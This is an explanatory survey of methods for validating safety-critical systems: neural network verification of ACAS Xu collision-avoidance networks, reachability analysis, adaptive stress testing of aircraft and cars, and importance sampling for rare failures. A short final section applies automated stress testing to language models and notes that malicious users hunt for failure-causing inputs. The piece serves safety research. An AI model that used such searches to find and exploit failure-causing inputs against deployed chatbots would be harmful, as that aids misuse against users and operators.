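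*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the prototype networks became a standard test for these tools. The competition tests properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries, and allows 116 seconds per query. In 2026, three tools solved all 186, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, typically needed about two seconds per network for property 1, which has now been proved for all 45 networks.

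Reluplex had timed out on property 7. Judging by the order of the queries, the property is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Vibecheck, another of the three tools, came second overall. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

The leading tools calculate a guaranteed range for the output of every node, as in the splitting example above. If the ranges don't settle a query, the tools divide it into cases and try again, processing many cases in parallel on graphics processors. They can handle much larger networks than the ACAS Xu prototypes, which have about 13,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Queries about smaller networks can also be hard. The same tool solved 63% of a set of 60 queries about smaller image classifiers, which the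 organisers had chosen partly because they were hard.

Rounding remains a weakness of the 2017 work. Reluplex uses floating-point numbers, which computers round at each step, because exact arithmetic would have been too slow. The program measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that these checks raise confidence in the results but do not guarantee them.

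At least one of the 2017 answers looks doubtful. Reluplex tested property 2 on 36 networks and reported counterexamples for 35. The 2026 results, matched by the order of the queries, include counterexamples for only 34, and several tools proved the property for the other two networks. Rounding, a bug, or a slight difference in how the competition states the property could explain the discrepancy.

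Rounding also caused a problem in the competition, which used to accept counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a tiny amount. One tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and a tool can no longer lose points because of another tool's refutation that depends on rounding in the output. Ladner and colleagues would like tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check.

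### From one decision to a whole encounter

Even a flawless proof of the ten properties would not show that aircraft avoid each other, because each property concerns a single decision. Property 3, for instance, requires the network to command a turn when an intruder approaches head-on, but does not specify the direction. A network that always turned the aircraft towards the intruder would satisfy it.

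Julian and Kochenderfer addressed this in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) and *Reachability Analysis for Neural Network Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2021). They divide the possible encounters into small cells, each covering a range of positions and headings, and use a verifier to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. From these advisories and the limits on how the aircraft can move, they calculate every cell the encounter could reach next, and they repeat the calculation to find every cell it could ever reach. If none of these cells contains a near mid-air collision (NMAC), the network is safe for the whole encounter.

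The method treats an encounter that reaches any part of a cell as if it could be anywhere in that cell, so it may report a collision that could never happen, but it should not miss a real one. Julian and Kochenderfer used it to prove that networks modelled on ACAS X were safe, for both vertical and horizontal advisories. The proofs assume limits on how the aircraft manoeuvre, and when the researchers relaxed those limits, some encounters became potentially unsafe. The method can also allow for pilot delays and sensor errors, as long as these can be bounded.

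### Controllers that use a camera

Each ACAS Xu network has five inputs, all with a clear physical meaning. A camera image, by contrast, has thousands of pixels, and most combinations of pixel values don't resemble anything a camera would record. Proving a controller safe for every possible image would be very hard, and the property would probably be false anyway. The engineer therefore needs to describe the images the aircraft could actually see.

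Sydney Katz, Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer proposed a way to verify controllers that take images as input in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021). Their controller steers a taxiing aircraft using camera images shrunk to 8 × 16 pixels. They trained a second network, the generator, to draw the image the camera would record from a given position and heading. Two further inputs vary the image to represent changes in the surroundings. Connecting the generator to the controller makes a single network that existing tools can verify, because it has four inputs instead of 128. The researchers proved that the controller would keep the aircraft on the runway and steer it towards the centre.

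The combined network has since become a competition benchmark too, with 60 queries about whether its output stays close to that of a simpler model. Nine tools solved all 60 in 2026.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. If the generator never learned to produce images of wet runways, the proof doesn't apply to such images. Sydney Katz and her co-authors therefore also measured how much of the range of plausible images their generator captured. That measurement is statistical, so the overall case for safety combines proof with statistical evidence.

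In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) avoid the need for a generator by applying Reluplex only to the last layers of an image classifier, which work with features extracted by earlier layers. They could show, for example, that small changes to the features of a handwritten 6 would not change the classifier's answer, while somewhat larger ones would change it to 5. This result is weaker than a proof about images, because a small change to the features is not the same as a small change to the image.

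Conditions may also change after the proof is complete. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues propose measuring how far an old guarantee still applies. They build a model of a camera-based system's errors from data, giving each error probability as a range instead of a single number, and calculate the lowest probability of safe behaviour that the model allows. They then collect data in the new environment and estimate how likely the true error probabilities there are to fall within those ranges.

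The result is a guarantee such as 95% confidence that the system will behave safely at least 99% of the time. The researchers tested the method on a simulated route-following task and on a standard toy problem in which a car must build up enough speed to climb a hill. Both are far simpler than landing or taxiing an aircraft.

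## Searching for failures and estimating their probability

A self-driving truck, with its sensors, tracking software, planner and brakes, is far too complex for current verifiers to handle. Engineers can still run its software in a simulator and look for conditions that make the truck crash.

In the usual arrangement, which Corso and colleagues describe in their survey, the *system under test* operates in a simulated environment and the tester chooses the *disturbances*, such as sensor noise, gusts of wind or a pedestrian's movements. A probability model, built from data or expert judgement, gives the likelihood of each sequence of disturbances. A precise rule, such as the definition of a near mid-air collision (NMAC), determines what counts as a failure. The tester doesn't need to know how the system works inside, only what happens when it runs.

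The survey separates three tasks:

- *Falsification* looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail.
- *Most-likely-failure analysis* looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability.
- *Failure probability estimation* works out how often the system would fail if disturbances occurred at their modelled rates.

For the car at the crosswalk, falsification might find a failure in which a pedestrian sprints into the side of the passing car, which engineers can do little to prevent. The most likely failure is usually a better guide to what needs fixing. But it doesn't give the overall risk, because a thousand other failures can together be more probable than the most likely one.

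Random trial and error is slow when failures are rare, so most methods measure how close each run came to failing. The simplest measure is the smallest distance between the vehicles. If the safety rule is a logical formula, testers can use its *robustness*, the margin by which a run satisfies it. For example, if a car must always stay at least 2 metres from pedestrians, a run in which the closest distance is 5 metres has a robustness of 3, and a run in which it is 1.5 metres has a robustness of −0.5.

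### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure by treating the search itself as an MDP. The tester is the decision-maker, and its actions are the disturbances. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, give the tester these rewards:

- log p(x | s) at each step, where p(x | s) is the probability density of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in failure
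- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance

The reward uses a logarithm because an MDP adds rewards, whereas the probabilities of successive disturbances multiply. Adding logarithms has the same effect as multiplying probabilities. Suppose one crash needs disturbances with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.01, and another needs 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. The products are 0.0025 and 0.004, so the tester should prefer the second crash, which needs three mildly unusual events rather than one very rare one. The bonus has to be large enough that any failure scores better than an uneventful run.

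The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program that hid its internal state, so the tester could not return to a promising moment and try something else. Lee and colleagues solved this by letting the tester choose the seeds of the simulator's random number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so the tester can return to any moment by replaying them. A tree search then spends most of its runs on the branches that have scored well, while still trying less-explored ones.

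The pilots' own manoeuvres were the only disturbances in the ACAS X study. The simulated sensors had no noise, and pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to later ones after three. The researchers searched 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 runs for each, and found a near mid-air collision in 18 encounters. In a separate comparison, plain random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% success rate does not measure collision risk, because the tester chose the manoeuvres.

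In several of these encounters, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting. That pilot was then below the other aircraft and began the advised climb towards it. The researchers judged many of the other failures very unlikely in practice, such as those in which a pilot manoeuvred hard against an advisory before obeying it.

Searches of 100 three-aircraft encounters found 25 near mid-air collisions. Some occurred because ACAS X coordinates climbs and descents between only two aircraft at a time, so three aircraft can all receive conflicting messages. In these cases, all three got the same vertical instruction and closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem, which also affected TCAS, and were working on it.

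Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side, rewarding the tester when one system failed and the other didn't. They kept the ten best runs from each of 2,700 starting positions. ACAS X alone failed in 28 of these 27,000 runs. When the researchers reversed the roles, TCAS alone failed in 39. Some of the ACAS X failures occurred because it tends to wait before alerting, which leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

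### The crosswalk study

Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, moved the method to a simulated car approaching a crosswalk at 25 miles per hour. The car used a modified version of the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for following traffic. The tester controlled the pedestrians' accelerations and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The researchers compared tree search with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose disturbances. A score closer to zero means a more likely collision:

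| Scenario | Tree search: simulator steps | Tree search: score | Neural network: simulator steps | Neural network: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian near the road | 491 million | −131 | 0.8 million | −62 |
| One pedestrian farther back | 1.85 million | −38 | 0.8 million | −1.7 |
| Two pedestrians | 1.61 billion | −161 | 1 million | −52 |

The network found likelier collisions than tree search did in all three scenarios, but the evidence that it is faster is weaker. Koren and colleagues write that it needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search, though their figures for the second scenario give 43%. They also multiplied the average step count for a single tree search by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario averaged about 18,500 steps, far fewer than the network used.

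Only the second scenario revealed a fault in the car. It did not respond to pedestrians until they stepped into the road, which left it little time to brake, and the researchers suggested that it also take account of pedestrians beyond the kerb. In the other two scenarios, the researchers considered the pedestrian at fault for walking into the car's path. They proposed counting only collisions for which the car is responsible, which requires a formal definition of blame. A more realistic pedestrian model would also help, since the simulated pedestrians held their course on average whatever the car did.

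### How many runs a rare failure takes

Plain simulation estimates the probability of failure by dividing the number of failures by the number of runs. If the true probability is P, then N runs produce about NP failures, give or take √(NP). The relative error is therefore about 1/√(NP), and an error of 10% requires 100 failures. If P is one in a million, that takes 100 million runs. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

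Runs without any failures also carry some information. If N random runs produce none, engineers can be 95% confident that P is below about 3/N. Showing that P is below one in a million therefore takes 3 million failure-free runs. (The survey by Corso and colleagues offers a more general formula, Hoeffding's inequality, that would require 1.8 trillion.)

*Importance sampling* reduces the number of runs by drawing disturbances from a different distribution, the *proposal* q, that makes failures common. It then corrects for having done so:

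P̂ = (1/N) · Σ [p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)] · F(xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the sequence of disturbances in run i, p is its probability in the disturbance model, and F is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. If q makes a failure a thousand times more likely than p does, that failure counts for a thousandth as much.

Suppose an ideal proposal produces failures in half of all runs and keeps the different failures in their true proportions. Each failure then has a weight of P/0.5, or 2P. Each run contributes 2P or 0 with equal probability, so the mean and standard deviation are both P. The relative error after N runs is therefore 1/√N, so 100 runs give the same 10% error that took 100 million runs before.

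A proposal that produced only failures, in their true proportions, would do even better. Every run would have a weight of exactly P, so a single run would give the answer. But calculating that weight requires knowing P, so engineers have to approximate the ideal proposal from failures they have already found.

A poor approximation can give badly misleading estimates. Suppose a system has two kinds of failure, each with a probability of 0.5 in a million, and the proposal produces the first in half of all runs and the second in one run in 10,000. About 99% of 100-run batches will contain no failure of the second kind and will give an estimate of about 0.5 in a million, half the true figure. In nearly all the remaining batches, a single failure of the second kind will raise the estimate to about 50 in a million. The method is correct on average, but an engineer who runs one batch will probably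 get a stable, plausible estimate that is too low.

One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from the original distribution, which limits how large any weight can become. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026), from Berkeley and the risk-management company DNV, uses this limit to derive an upper bound on the failure probability at a chosen level of confidence. A hundred runs can give a good estimate, but a guarantee can take far more. With half the runs from the original distribution, the paper's formula requires at least 17 million runs to certify a probability below one in a million at 95% confidence, however good the rest of the proposal is.

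### Learning the whole range of failures

A good proposal must cover every important kind of failure. Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to learn the full range of failures with a diffusion model, the kind of neural network that many image generators use. The model starts from random numbers and refines them step by step into a realistic sample. Each sample was a sequence of 23 errors in a car's measurements of another vehicle at a four-way intersection.

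The researchers began with random errors, ran the simulations, and trained the model on the 10% of runs that came closest to a collision. They generated new errors with the model and repeated the process, so each round came closer to collisions. They trained a separate model for each direction from which the other vehicle could arrive.

To check the results, they ran plain simulations on a computer cluster for three weeks. With the other vehicle arriving from the south, 707.2 million runs produced 1,028 collisions, or 1.45 per million. After 16 hours of training on one graphics card, 21% of the diffusion model's samples caused a collision. An older technique, which fits a single bell curve to the failures, found no collisions.

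For vehicles from the other directions, only 0.5% to 1.6% of the model's samples caused collisions, and the older technique had a higher rate for vehicles from the north. Wang and colleagues also measured coverage, the extent to which the samples reproduced the variety of collisions in the plain simulations. Coverage, on a scale from 0 to 1, was between 0.78 and 0.90 for three directions but only 0.43 for the west, so the model missed many of the failures there.

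These rates don't apply to real cars because the researchers set the noise level high enough to produce a reasonable number of failures. They also didn't estimate the probability of the failures they generated. Doing so by importance sampling would require the density q(x) of each sample, which diffusion models don't readily provide.

### A commercial truck planner

Nearly all of this work tested simple academic driving programs. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, July 2026) reports tests of a commercial planner for self-driving trucks. Six of the nine authors, including Kochenderfer, work in the Stanford department that houses SISL, though the paper doesn't name the laboratory. The other three work at Torc Robotics, which helped fund the study through the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

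In the main test, another vehicle cut in front of the truck on a highway while the tester added errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With random errors, the truck's planner had no collisions in 2,000 runs, whereas the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40% of its runs. Still, 2,000 runs without a collision show only that the planner's collision probability under this noise is probably below 0.15%.

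The researchers then trained two search methods for 1,000 runs each and evaluated them on 300 more. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of these runs. DiFS, a diffusion method like the one above, caused nine collisions, or 3.1%. In four of the nine, the truck could not physically have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers attributed the other five to the planner.

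Adaptive stress testing found more collisions than DiFS, but it suffered from *mode collapse*, meaning it kept producing variations on one pattern. Its collisions were also much less probable than those from DiFS, even though the method is meant to find likely failures. It had learned to cause a crash by pushing the other vehicle's apparent position to the left, but it also added unnecessary errors to the right.

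Warner and colleagues looked for common structure in 300 of these failures using principal component analysis, which summarises many sequences by the few patterns that explain most of their variation. They found three groups, and errors along the road mattered more than errors across it. Replaying a typical sequence from each group caused collisions in every scenario they tried. Three groups are easier to investigate than 300 separate crashes, but the study does not report a repair to the planner or a comparison with real driving.

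### What a search can miss

All these results depend on the simulator and the disturbance model. Lee and colleagues found NMACs in which one aircraft suddenly climbed or dived towards another. They judged these even rarer than their model implied, because the simulation left out the effect of the traffic warning that real pilots would have heard first.

Warner and colleagues did not model a particular sensor. They treated their simulated noise as an upper limit and argue that a sensor with smaller errors should be at least as safe. This is reasonable if real errors are smaller versions of the simulated ones. However, both studies treat errors or manoeuvres at successive moments as independent. A badly mounted sensor might place every vehicle slightly too far to the left for an entire journey. Each error would be small, but a model that assumes independence would treat the whole sequence as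 almost impossible. The same assumption led the crosswalk car to rely on two readings that detected nothing behind the van.

Repetition is easier to address. Adaptive stress testing looks for one most likely failure, so some repetition is expected, but testers can reward it for finding failures unlike earlier ones. In his thesis, Corso worked on a related problem, that a list of failures doesn't show what they have in common. His method evolves logical descriptions of the disturbances that lead to failure, giving engineers a rule as well as examples.

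A search that finds no failures is hard to interpret because, as Lee and colleagues note, there may be none to find or the search may have missed them. The 3/N rule doesn't help, because it applies only to random runs. Corso and colleagues describe *coverage* measures of how evenly the tests fill the space of possible disturbances, but that space is enormous. The intersection study has 23 measurements with four errors each, and testing every combination of just two values per error would take 2⁹² runs, or about 5 × 10²⁷. In a post about the survey, the Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how confident engineers can be in a system when no failure has been found.

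### The validation textbook and course

Proof can rule out failures that a search might miss, but only for simpler models. *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Corso and Moss, presents both approaches within one framework. MIT Press scheduled the 442-page book for 10 November 2026. According to Penguin Random House, it begins with how to formulate a validation problem, then covers falsification, failure probability, reachability analysis, explanations of failures, and monitoring a system while it runs.

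In the JuliaCon talk *Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems* (2025), a SISL doctoral student demonstrated how these parts work together, using the example of two aircraft on a collision course and a controller that receives faulty observations. The student used the same safety rule to find rare failures, estimate their probability, and calculate every state the aircraft could reach. However, estimating a probability requires knowing how likely each observation error is, while the reachability calculation requires a limit on the error's size. If the noise follows a bell curve, which has no such limit, the reachability proof covers only errors up to a chosen cutoff.

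Sydney Katz teaches Stanford University's course *Validation of Safety Critical Systems*, which follows much the same order. Students first fit and check models and write precise safety properties, and they finish with formal methods.

### Language models

Kochenderfer's language model project, which Schmidt Sciences funds, uses adaptive stress testing to automate the evaluation.

The black-box approach carries over well to language models, because an evaluator can run a model without looking inside it, and an automated tester can vary the input and learn from the results. The evaluator can test a chatbot as the real product, but needs simulated roads to test a truck and a simulated environment to test an AI agent that sends emails or changes files.

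Failure is harder to define for language models than for aircraft. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) depends only on distances, but whether an answer is harmful or misleading depends on context, and human and automated judges both make mistakes. A search guided by a faulty judge may find answers that the judge misclassified rather than real failures of the model.

It is also hard to estimate how likely an input is. Lincoln Laboratory could build its encounter model from months of radar data, but nobody has an equally good model of everything people might type. Testers can favour natural-sounding text, which should lead them to problems that ordinary users might meet. But malicious users will look for inputs that cause failures, however unusual, so a low failure rate in ordinary conversations is little reassurance about deliberate misuse.
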